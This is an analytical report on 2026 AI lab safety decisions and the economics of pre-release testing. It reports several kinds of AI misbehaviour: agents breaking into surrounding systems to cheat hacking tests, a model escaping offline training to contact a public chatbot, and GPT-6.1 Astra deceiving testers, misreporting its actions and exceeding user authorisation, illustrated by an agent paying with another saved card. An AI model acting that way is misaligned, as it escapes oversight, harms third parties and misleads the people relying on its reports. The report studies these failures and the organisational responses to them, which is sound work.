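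The company wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no dollar amount. The monitoring estimate gives some idea of the scale. If OpenAI has a fixed amount of computing power for a type of work and monitoring adds 20% to what each task needs, it can do only about 83% (100/120) as much of that work. A job that used to take 10 days would take 12, and unlike a two-week pause, this slowdown would continue.

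OpenAI supported its decision to release Astra with a test based on the July attack. The test gave models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

A later outside test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, had the opposite result. It found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two tests set different tasks, so both results may be correct. But even a company that designs its own test in good faith could miss a weakness that a different test would reveal.

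### The pause in September

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training and had meant to keep offline reached the internet and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped letting them use tools.

This was much better than in July, when nobody noticed for days. But it was slower than OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms, adopted in August, seemed to require. Since the alert came after 15 minutes, the stop should have come within about 45 minutes of the escape. The rule covers only the most serious alarms, and OpenAI may not have classed this one among them. If it did, its staff missed the deadline by well over an hour.

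The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and says it will do so until it has adequate safeguards.

After the July attack, OpenAI cut many of its research systems' connections to the internet but kept some for purposes such as recording results and checking identities. Before the restart, it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of these systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that was still connected. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After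 Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, also found several new vulnerabilities.

These findings cast doubt on the decision to restart the large training run on 28 August. OpenAI judged at the time that it had met its new security requirements, but 23 days later a model escaped from a training environment, and the company then discovered how many of its connections were unsafe. The August requirements were probably an improvement, but OpenAI had not tested them enough before relying on them.

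### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training of its most capable models was still on hold, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to do more than a user had authorised without asking first. The model that escaped on 20 September was a different one.

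Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". She said the new model was less likely to give up on a difficult task, which makes an agent more useful but can also lead it to carry on when it should stop and ask for permission.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to book the cheapest train to Manchester, and the booking site rejects her card. A model that stops at the first obstacle will report the problem. A model that keeps trying might find another card saved in her browser, buy the ticket with it and report only that the booking succeeded. The second model would score higher on a test that counted completed bookings.

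This is OpenAI's best example from 2026 of a test stopping a release, because the company acted before customers had the model. It also cancelled the launch over misbehaviour far less serious than the catastrophic harms its safety framework covers.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Customers are unlikely to trust an agent that misreports its own work, and the company already had Astra on sale, so it wasn't leaving the market to its rivals. Another public failure so soon after the July attack would have been very damaging. Jain's explanation may still be entirely accurate, but we can't tell from this decision what OpenAI would do with a similarly flawed model if it had no other model to compete with.

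Shelving the model may also turn out to be a delay. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6. On 18 November, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

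Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users. That is sensible when millions of people may use a product, but a lower standard for internal use would leave open the route used in the July attack. In November, OpenAI said it now monitored all internal use involving tools, in addition to the safety review it requires beforehand.

### Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. It said at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also reassigned about 150 engineers to the response.

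In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but six months later it chose to pause some of its training anyway. This demanded much less of Anthropic than the halt the old policy would have required. OpenAI, one of its main competitors, was also slowing down at the time, so Anthropic did not have to stop while its rivals carried on, which had been its main objection to the old promise. Both facts weaken the argument, which a defender of the new policy could make, that Anthropic's leaders did not need the old promise to act responsibly.

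The sequence also suggests that one company's disclosure can protect people from another company's mistakes. Anthropic might have kept testing the same way for months if OpenAI had not disclosed the attack.

Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while arguing that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had an interest in presenting Meta as able to restrain itself. The delay may well have been justified, but it is weak evidence about how Meta makes such decisions unless the company says what its testers found, how long it held the model back and what changed before the release.

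### What prompted each decision

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause, from July | The Hugging Face attack | Internal testing and training |
| OpenAI's delay of Astra, August | Test results measured against a written threshold | Parts of development and the public release |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | A model's escape, which monitoring detected | Training, evaluation and internal tool use |
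| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Test results | The public release |
| Anthropic's pauses, by August | Breaches found after OpenAI's disclosure | External cyber evaluations and some training |
| Meta's delay of a Muse model, by September | Safety and security concerns, according to Zuckerberg | The public release |

OpenAI presents its pauses as its own decisions, but outside pressure was growing throughout this period. By late September, journalists were investigating the company's security, and Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. Executives may have acted out of concern for safety, fear of the public reaction, or both.

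The delay of Astra is the only case where a rule written in advance clearly mattered. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework guided its response, as it had in June 2025 when its models approached the High level for biology. Without a written threshold, executives would have found it easier to treat Astra as just another improvement in hacking ability.

The rule still left OpenAI a lot of freedom, however, because the promise to halt development applied only once a model was Critical, and OpenAI decided when that was. On 7 August, the company said only that Astra *might* be Critical, and it allowed some training and evaluation that met its new security standards to continue. On 1 September, it made the designation final and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. OpenAI may simply have needed those weeks to finish testing.

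### How much credit do the executives deserve?

On a favourable reading, these events show the advantage of giving a few executives the power to act. Without waiting for a regulator or a long vote, OpenAI stopped work across its research systems and accepted delays to its most important projects, steps that few junior employees could have ordered.

OpenAI's executives also seem to have learned from the attack. In May, the company saw models escaping from a test and let the test continue. When one model escaped in September and reached a chatbot, OpenAI stopped training all its most capable models, even though the escape caused no known serious damage.

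On a less favourable reading, the executives changed their minds because other people were harmed. OpenAI had the same authority in May as in September, and could have stopped the evaluation before anyone attacked Hugging Face. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a later review found cases of internet access that OpenAI had missed at the time. OpenAI's own staff decided when it was safe to resume, and their judgment in August proved too optimistic.

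Both readings are consistent with the facts, because the first is about whether executives can stop dangerous work and the second is about when they choose to. Concentrated authority helps explain both why the response in July was fast and why two employees with a valid concern could do nothing when executives dismissed it. A modest improvement in monitoring before the attack would have helped the organisations whose systems the agents entered much more than the immediate halt after it.

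The less favourable reading could be too harsh, because the known pauses, like the leaked shortcuts, are not a representative sample. A company that finds a fault early and postpones an unannounced launch may never tell anyone about the delay. But companies also have good reason to publicise delays that make them look responsible.

A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn made it harder to be confident that future warnings will be taken more seriously. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, who said they had been raising concerns about model designs that could make AI systems harder to understand and control, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI says in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) that it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and never dismisses anyone for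 raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute the company's account and fear that the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that the remaining employees cannot easily tell who is right, because a company that had retaliated would also deny it. An employee who notices a model escaping from a test now has better monitoring to support her and a recent example of executives stopping work, but she may hesitate to report it because she knows that three colleagues who argued about safety lost their jobs.

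## How do fixed costs and the cost of delay affect safety testing?

A company that postpones a release to run a test pays for the test and also gives up whatever the product would have earned in the meantime. The lost earnings can be many times larger than the cost of the test. Executives may also consider the money they have already spent on training the model, which should not affect the decision.

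### Three kinds of cost

The cost of building a test programme is mostly fixed. Before a company can field-test a meal planner, its staff have to write a standard, recruit testers, train annotators and build software to record the conversations. That work costs about the same whether the planner will have ten thousand customers or a hundred million, and the company can reuse much of it for the next version.

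The cost of training a model is sunk by the time a company decides whether to release it, because no later choice can recover the money. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives an estimate of $40 million for training GPT-4 and a few cents for answering a query. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says the upfront cost of a leading model often exceeds $100 million. Neither training cost should affect whether the company runs a field test. If two models have the same prospects and the same possible faults, a test worth running on a model that cost $40 million is also worth running on one that cost $400 million.

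An executive who says the company has spent too much on a model to hold it back is therefore making a mistake, unless the company borrowed heavily to train the model and needs revenue soon to pay its lenders. In that case, the debt makes waiting more expensive, rather than the amount already spent.

The cost of delay is the profit and market position a company expects to lose for each week it postpones a release. It depends partly on how much the product would earn and how soon a rival might offer something similar. Executives can reduce it by keeping a tested alternative ready, as OpenAI's leaders did with an earlier version of GPT-4o.

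Figures for the cost of testing are much harder to find than figures for training. The preparedness team member who defended GPT-4o's one-week test said its human evaluators cost OpenAI hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even $900,000 would be little more than 2% of the estimated cost of training GPT-4. However, the evaluator figure covers only part of one model's testing and excludes the salaries of OpenAI's own staff. The cost of OpenAI's new monitoring, by contrast, grows with the amount of work monitored.

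### When is a test worth its cost?

A company that cares only about profit should run a test if:

*fall in the chance of failure × loss the company would bear > fixed cost of the test + weeks of delay × weekly cost of delay*

"Failure" here means that a serious fault reaches customers. Testing makes failure less likely only if the company acts on the result by fixing the fault or cancelling the release. If executives have already decided to launch regardless of what the testers find, the test does not reduce the chance of failure, and any money spent on it is wasted.

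The table applies the rule to invented numbers. In every row, the test costs $5 million and cuts the chance of failure by 5 percentage points, for example from 8% to 3%.

| Company and timing | Loss it would bear | Value of the test to it | Delay | Test plus delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, tests after development | $2bn | $100m | 4 weeks at $50m | $205m | Skip |
| Large, tests during development | $2bn | $100m | 1 week at $50m | $55m | Test |
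| Small, tests after development | $40m | $2m | 4 weeks at $0.2m | $5.8m | Skip |

Both companies skip the test when it comes after development, but for different reasons. The large company would skip even a free test, because the delay would cost it $200 million, twice what the test is worth to it. It would accept a delay of up to 1.9 weeks. The small company would skip the test even if it caused no delay, because the test costs $5 million and is worth only $2 million to it. A government grant that paid for testing would therefore change the small company's decision but not the large one's. The small company would also test if it could spread the $5 million over ten releases, which would lower its total cost per release to $1.3 million.

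The large company can shorten the delay by testing during development, but the testers will miss any fault that a later change introduces. Even if this makes an early test less effective, a test that delays release by only one week still pays for itself if it cuts the chance of failure by more than 2.75 percentage points, a little over half of the reduction the table assumes. A company can also save time by paying testers to practise before the finished model arrives.

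The rule is less precise than it looks because nobody knows the chance of failure before the test. If the safety team thinks a four-week test would cut that chance by 11 percentage points instead of 5, the test's value to the large company rises to $220 million and the test goes ahead. An executive who wants to launch can justify skipping the test by choosing the lower estimate, which she may sincerely believe. The weekly cost of delay is also a guess, although it may look more reliable because it probably comes from a sales forecast.

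### Harm that the company doesn't pay for

The calculation so far counts only the company's own loss. Suppose a failure of the large company's product would also do $10 billion of harm to other people. Cutting the chance of failure by 5 percentage points is then worth $600 million to society, nearly three times the $205 million cost of the four-week test. The company still skips the test because only $100 million of that benefit is its own.

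The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes conditions in which this gap is likely to arise. Companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and many of the people AI systems could hurt are not customers. For example, someone can use an AI system to make intimate images of a person who has never used the product and did not consent to the images.

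Society's cost of delay can also differ from the company's. Some of the $50 million a week would go to a rival, so society doesn't lose it. But customers who wait lose the benefit of the product, which may be worth more to them than its price. In this example, delay would have to cost society almost $149 million a week before skipping the four-week test became the right choice overall.

Legal liability can align the two decisions even if it makes the company pay for only part of the harm. If the large company expected to pay more than 21% of the $10 billion, its own total loss would exceed $4.1 billion and the four-week test would be worth its cost.

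### Do expensive models make companies less careful?

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* argues that the economics of AI discourage spending on safety. A company pays a great deal once to develop a model and can then serve additional users cheaply. The leader can therefore capture a large market quickly, while the company in second place is at a serious disadvantage. This gives a developer a strong incentive to test less thoroughly if doing so could put it in the lead. The report also cites network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, and compares AI with social media, where people joined the platforms their friends already used.

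In the decision rule, low running costs make delay more expensive because each week of sales is more profitable. For example, two companies might each expect to take in $60 million a week from a new advice service. One uses a chatbot that costs $10 million a week to run, so each week of delay costs it $50 million. The other employs human advisers for $50 million a week and won't pay them until the launch, so each week of delay costs it only $10 million. If both valued a four-week test at $100 million, the second company would run it, at a total cost of $45 million, including $40 million from the delay. The first company would skip it because the delay alone would cost $200 million.

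But the same economics can encourage testing. A company that serves many users cheaply can spread the cost of a test over all of them, and it has more revenue to lose if a scandal drives them away. The report's argument therefore depends heavily on competition. A four-week delay mostly postpones revenue if customers will wait for the product, but it does much more damage if they sign up with a rival and stay there.

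Companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed if being first in AI brings little advantage. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) accepts that responsible development is particularly costly when being first is valuable, but cites research arguing that the advantages of entering a market late often outweigh those of entering early. For example, a later company can learn from the first one's mistakes.

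According to the 2025 report, direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. The report found "cause for concern" in economic theory and empirical studies of other markets, but the four works it cited for its general claim dealt with labour standards, pollution standards, digital platforms and the sharing of intellectual property. Its example of companies cutting corners on safety came from airlines. It also noted that companies had a reason to be careful, since a risky release could damage their reputation and users' trust.

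The 2026 edition says that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" compared with those that put speed first. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work over the long term is limited. The competitive disadvantage is plausible but not certain, because competition could also push companies towards safer products.

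### When competition rewards safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models how this could happen. It considers one AI developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it for customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the developer's does not.

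The developer first decides how much safety training to give its model. It then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can add safety training of its own before deciding how much to sell. More training reduces the agency's cost per sale, *c*, because the chatbot makes fewer expensive mistakes:

*c* = *a* + *b* / *N*^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained chatbot, *b* sets how expensive its mistakes are, *N* is the effective number of training examples, and β describes how quickly extra examples reduce mistakes. An agency adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. If each example costs λ, and *A* measures how much the agency's profit falls when its cost per sale rises, it aims for:

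*N* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Competition raises *A* above the level that would maximise the agencies' combined profit, because an agency with lower costs takes customers from the others. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry they are mostly a transfer. With five agencies, moderately similar services (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, each agency aims for about 53% more safety training than it would if the agencies decided jointly.

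Adding competitors does not always make chatbots safer, because it also leaves each agency with less profit to protect, so the agency trains its chatbot less. In the same example, the agencies' target is still about 3% below the level that would be best for companies and customers together, even before counting the harm that mistakes do to customers.

The developer has a weaker incentive than the agencies to invest in safety training, because its training helps every agency but it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it gets half the gains in each negotiation, charges a flat subscription, and faces sharply diminishing returns because its general training data only partly suits the agencies' needs (set to 0.5 in the model). While the agencies are still adding their own training, the developer will collect roughly a quarter of the examples that would maximise the industry's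 profit. The agencies would be better off as a group if they paid it to collect more, but they negotiate separately and none wants to pay for a benefit that the others will share.

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces total safety training as long as the companies stay in the market. If the minimum is very strict, the agencies could decide not to use AI, or the developer could leave. Fines for accidents and subsidies both increase training, but fines reduce profit and subsidies cost taxpayers money.

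The model leaves out the two costs that matter most in the decision rule. It has no fixed cost of setting up a test programme, because safety spending rises in proportion to the number of examples, and it has no launch date to delay. It also excludes catastrophic risks, and assumes that the agencies are alike and that extra safety training never makes the chatbot less useful. The model gives good reason to doubt that competition always reduces safety, but it can't be used to predict whether a company will wait four weeks for a field test.

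### When companies race for a prize

Competition looks more dangerous in models where companies race to be first. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI: Compute Pricing and the Safety Tax* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) assumes that each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, which cancels the prize and hurts everyone.

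In a hypothetical race between two equal developers, each has a 50% chance of winning, and each one's performance rises with the square root of the computing power it devotes to performance. If one developer moves 19% of that computing power to safety, its performance falls by 10% and its chance of winning drops to 47.4%. It bears that loss alone, but its rival shares the benefit of a lower risk of disaster. Both developers therefore have reason to spend too little on safety.

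Jensen and colleagues wanted to know whether more expensive computing power would make the race safer. The answer depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, which they call θ. They write a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster as:

*s* = *A* × (safety computing)^α / (performance)^θ

If *s* is 4, the odds of avoiding disaster are four to one, or an 80% chance. Performance grows with computing power raised to the power β. (Jensen and colleagues' *A* and β are different quantities from those in Tsoy's model.) When the developers are identical, a higher price improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

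For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both safety and performance. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by about 16%, because the added risk from higher performance outweighs the benefit of the extra safety work. Making computing power more expensive then helps, because it slows performance more than safety. If θ is 0.5, doubling both raises the odds by about 19%, and a higher price would make the race more dangerous.

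In the model, a small discount on computing power for one developer can increase the risk of disaster, but a big enough discount brings the risk close to zero. The favoured developer no longer has to worry about rivals and can use its cheap computing power for safety. Anthropic's 2026 policy follows similar logic by making a pause depend on whether the company has a significant lead. Helping a cautious developer is less reliable, because if it is only somewhat more cautious than its rival, the help may push the rival to cut corners and reduce safety overall.

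Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them mathematically. The developers in their model also make all their choices at once, so the model does not represent the passage of time. Safety takes up some of a developer's computing power, and the cost of delay appears only indirectly, as a lower chance of winning.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that ordinary models of research and development treat safety testing as a fixed cost or a temporary delay, whereas in a race to build AI as capable as people, testing could determine whether the result is valuable or ruinous. Yet if the chance of ruin is the same whichever company builds it first, a company gains no protection by waiting. In the decision rule, the fall in the chance of failure would be zero, so multiplying it by the loss would also give zero,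 however large the loss.

That reasoning applies only to a disaster that a rival could cause just as easily. A company that tests its own meal planner reduces the risk to its own customers no matter what its rivals do. Even in a race, a large enough danger can restrain all the companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies decide how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. In the model, the companies can race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to hold back when they can't see each other's capabilities.

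### Do airlines cut corners under financial pressure?

The 2025 safety report says that airlines with high fixed costs and thin profit margins sometimes cut corners on safety, citing a review article by the economist Nancy Rose. Her earlier study links profit with safety, but it doesn't show that high fixed costs or competition were responsible.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins (the share of revenue left after operating expenses) in the previous year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with an accident rate about 7% lower, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42 for a typical airline in the 1980s. This estimate was fairly imprecise, but the link became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own average. The link therefore did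 not arise only because well-run airlines were both safer and more profitable.

Small airlines seemed to account for most of the effect. For the six largest, including American, Delta and United, profit had no clear relationship with accidents. The largest airlines reported more incidents, which are dangerous events that stop short of an accident, when profits were higher. Rose suggested that big airlines might have easier access to money or face closer inspection by regulators.

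All of these airlines had to buy and maintain aircraft, so comparing their profits can't show what would have happened if their fixed costs had been lower. The findings are better evidence about the effects of being short of money than about the effects of fixed costs. If they apply to AI at all, they are a reason to worry about a developer that urgently needs revenue, which is a narrower concern than the one in the safety report.

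The end of US controls on fares and routes in 1978 offers a better test of competition. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), an earlier version of the review that the safety report cites, found that accident rates kept falling roughly in line with their previous trend. For the established airlines, accidents per million departures were 54% lower in 1979–85 than in 1970–78, and accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%. New airlines had a higher rate of fatal accidents, mainly because of a few carriers, but their overall accident rates were generally no worse. Government safety rules remained in force throughout, so this is evidence about competition with a legal minimum, and it is of little use for judging a market without one.

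Rose's review also casts doubt on reputation as a safeguard. In one study of 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the next trading day, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Under the decision rule, reducing the chance of such a loss by 5 percentage points is worth only $600,000. After a DC-10 crashed in 1989, a third of passengers who would normally have booked that type of aircraft avoided it for two weeks, but bookings had nearly recovered within eight weeks. Some estimates of lost ticket sales exceeded $100 million per crash, but they came from only 13 accidents and were very imprecise.

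Passengers notice a late flight much more easily than poor maintenance, and competition seems to improve punctuality. The US transport department's *Report on the Effects of Limited Competition on Airline Flight Delays* (2014) estimated that delays became 25.3% longer when the number of airlines serving a market fell from three to two. Competition should likewise do more to speed up a slow chatbot than to fix one that occasionally gives dangerous advice, because few customers can judge the danger for themselves.

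Later research broadly supports the link with financial health. Noronha and Singal (2004), in *Financial health and airline safety*, found that airlines with a bond rating one full letter grade higher had a 10% lower probability of a mishap. Khadivar, Murphy and Walker (2024), in *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, studied 372 airlines in 70 countries and found fewer accidents at profitable airlines and at those with well-qualified directors and stable leadership. An airline in financial trouble may still protect some kinds of safety spending. INSEAD Knowledge's *How airlines manage conflicts between profits and safety* suggests that senior managers who suspect that cost-cutting elsewhere has created risks may try to compensate when deciding whether to replace aircraft.

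Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a different pattern in data on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. BYU reports that accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its financial target. Each 10% deviation above or below the target was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Earlier studies had looked for a straight-line relationship between profit and safety, which may be why some of them contradicted each other.

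Madsen doubts that managers consciously decide to cut safety spending to meet a target. He thinks people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without noticing. He expects the same pattern in other industries, although he has tested it only in airlines. An AI company two weeks from an announced launch is also close to a goal, and its executives may underestimate how much they could still learn from an unfinished field test.

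## Do larger companies test more carefully than smaller ones?

Larger companies expect to spend much more on responsible AI than smaller ones do. But they usually have more products to test, so each product may get less attention. The answer also depends on what "larger" means.

| What is large | How it can help testing | How it can hurt testing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Pays for specialists, testers and software | Each week of delay may cost more |
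| Headcount | Someone probably knows the relevant field | Each team may assume another has checked |
| Number of users | A small trial can reveal rare faults | A missed fault harms more people |
| Number of products and updates | Teams can reuse tests and tools | Reviewers have less time for each release |

A start-up with 40 employees whose only product is a meal planner is small by most of these measures, but it may have more testers per product than a company with 70,000 employees and thousands of updates a year.

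A company with many users is more likely to encounter rare failures in a field test. Suppose a meal planner gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. If a company with 100 million users tested it on 1% of them, and each had one conversation, it would expect about 100 dangerous answers. A company with 10,000 users that also tested it on 1% of them would have only a 1% chance of seeing even one. The larger company still has to notice the dangerous answers, and Microsoft missed complaints about its chatbot in India. If the company misses them, a full release will give dangerous advice to about 10,000 people.

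A well-known company also has more reputation to lose. However, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) quotes an anonymous former Meta employee who said that every new Meta product attracts intense scrutiny, which regularly reveals problems the company should have taken more seriously. If that is right, Meta released products with faults even though it knew the public would look for them.

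### How spending rises with revenue

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the state of AI, includes figures on companies' 2025 plans for spending on responsible AI. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey asked business leaders how much they expected to invest in putting responsible AI into practice. This could include hiring specialists, building or buying technical systems, and legal services.

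| Company's annual revenue | Expected to spend under $5m | $5m to $25m | $25m or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1bn | 80% | 18% | about 2% |
| $1bn to $10bn | 59% | 32% | 9% |
| $10bn to $30bn | 44% | 43% | about 13% |
| $30bn or more | 18% | 41% | 41% |

Larger companies clearly spend more on responsible AI in total, which matters because many testing costs are fixed. But they don't necessarily spend a larger share of their revenue. A company with revenue of $30 billion that spends $25 million on responsible AI spends 83 cents per $1,000 of revenue, while a company with revenue of $400 million that spends $2 million spends $5 per $1,000.

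The table shows expected spending, not actual spending, and it doesn't separate testing from legal advice. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports about 500 survey respondents, all responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment. Dividing them into four groups could leave only a few dozen in the smallest, which would make its percentages imprecise. The survey also left out China, so it can't show how large Chinese developers compare.

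McKinsey also scored each company's "maturity" from 1 (basic responsible-AI practices developed) to 4 (a comprehensive programme in full operation). The average was 2.3. Companies that invested at least $25 million scored significantly higher, which is some evidence that spending more improves procedures. However, the scores are based on answers from people who often run those procedures, and companies that already take the work seriously are likely to give it a larger budget.

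Revenue doesn't determine the budget, either. An earlier edition of the survey, McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, found that among companies with revenue above $10 billion, roughly equal shares invested at the highest and lowest levels. All of these companies could have afforded a serious testing programme, so executives' choices probably explain the difference better than a lack of money does.

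In the 2025 survey, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI, 48% named limited resources or budgets, and only 14% named a lack of executive support. But executives set the budget, so some of the 48% may have been indirectly describing a lack of executive support.

Large companies also have more departments that could take charge. When asked which function had primary responsibility for AI governance, 21% of respondents said information security, 19% said risk and compliance, 17% said a dedicated AI governance role, and 13% said data and analytics. Another 5% said no function had primary responsibility. Companies without a clearly accountable function had an average maturity score of 1.8, compared with 2.6 for those that gave the job to AI governance specialists or to internal audit and ethics teams. A large company can afford specialists,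 but it gets less from them if nobody knows which department should act on their findings. This was the problem for the product managers who assumed another team had already approved their product.

### More money, but also more to test

Large companies use AI more widely. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a separate and larger survey, found that 54% of respondents at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion were scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third at smaller ones. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, and 36% of respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

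Neither survey reports spending per product or per release, which we would need to answer this question. For example, a company that spends $40 million a year on responsible AI and has 400 AI products, each with four releases a year, would have $25,000 for each release. A start-up that spends $1 million a year on one product, also with four releases, would have $250,000 for each, ten times as much.

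A larger company may still do the better job if it can reuse its tests. An allergen check written for a meal planner could also work for a shopping assistant and a restaurant guide, so $25,000 might pay for a lot of testing. Reuse helps much less when a product brings a new kind of risk, because nobody has written a test for it yet.

### Meta's plan to automate risk reviews

For years, Meta's staff reviewed new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to assess whether they could violate privacy, harm minors or spread false information. A product team could not send an update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it.

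In 2025, Allyn and Bond of the American broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents that described a plan to automate up to 90% of these reviews. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them, which the team must confirm it has met before launch. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. The product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

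Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human expertise for novel and complex issues, and was auditing the automated decisions. It told Fortune (2025) that the technology would make low-risk decisions more consistent and predictable. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a Meta executive confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions. He said the company had looked for decisions it could write down in advance, so that a system could apply them "rather than having people remember to do things". In his example, people would write rules on deleting data, and a system would apply them to a new product before a final human review.

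This is a good use of automation, because a reviewer who checks the same deletion rule for the five-hundredth time will sometimes miss a mistake that software would catch. But the documents also showed that Meta was considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Meta's reply and the documents don't necessarily conflict, since even a product for teenagers gets minor updates, but it matters who decides that an update is minor.

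Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to become experts. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. He accepted that automation could streamline the reviews but thought quality would suffer if Meta took it too far. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable to automation. She said a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI because people can only do so much in the time they have, but she also wanted people to check the systems.

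An example shows when each would be right. Suppose a company makes 1,000 updates a month and 50 of them have a serious fault. If its reviewers look at all 1,000, they have to hurry, so they catch 40% of the faults, or 20. If software handles 900, the reviewers can study the other 100 carefully and catch 80% of the faults in those.

| Faulty updates that reach human reviewers | Faults that reviewers catch |
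|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 32 |
| 25 of 50 | 20 |
| 15 of 50 | 12 |

Leaving aside any faults that the software catches itself, automation makes the company safer only if more than half of the faulty updates reach a human reviewer. Whether they do depends on how honestly and knowledgeably product teams fill in the questionnaire. Engineers know their product well, so they may spot risks that a distant reviewer would miss. But they may also be tempted to understate those risks, because reporting them could delay the launch.

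The calculation assumes that the company keeps all its reviewers. Meta cut more than 100 risk-team jobs in October 2025, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, the company's chief privacy officer, told employees that moving from individual manual reviews to a more automated process had produced more accurate and reliable results. According to the article, AI reviews low-risk updates and people audit them later, while people still review updates with high or novel risks.

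The cuts weaken the argument that automation lets reviewers concentrate on difficult cases, because Meta used at least part of the time it saved to reduce staff. The remaining reviewers could still have more time for each difficult case if their workload shrank by more than their number did. Protti's claim about accuracy may also be correct, but outsiders would need the audit results to check it, including how often auditors found a serious risk in an update the system had classed as low-risk.

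Meta had 75,945 employees in June 2025, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025). A cut of 100 jobs is about 0.13% of that number. A company can therefore lose a significant part of its capacity to review products while its headcount barely changes.

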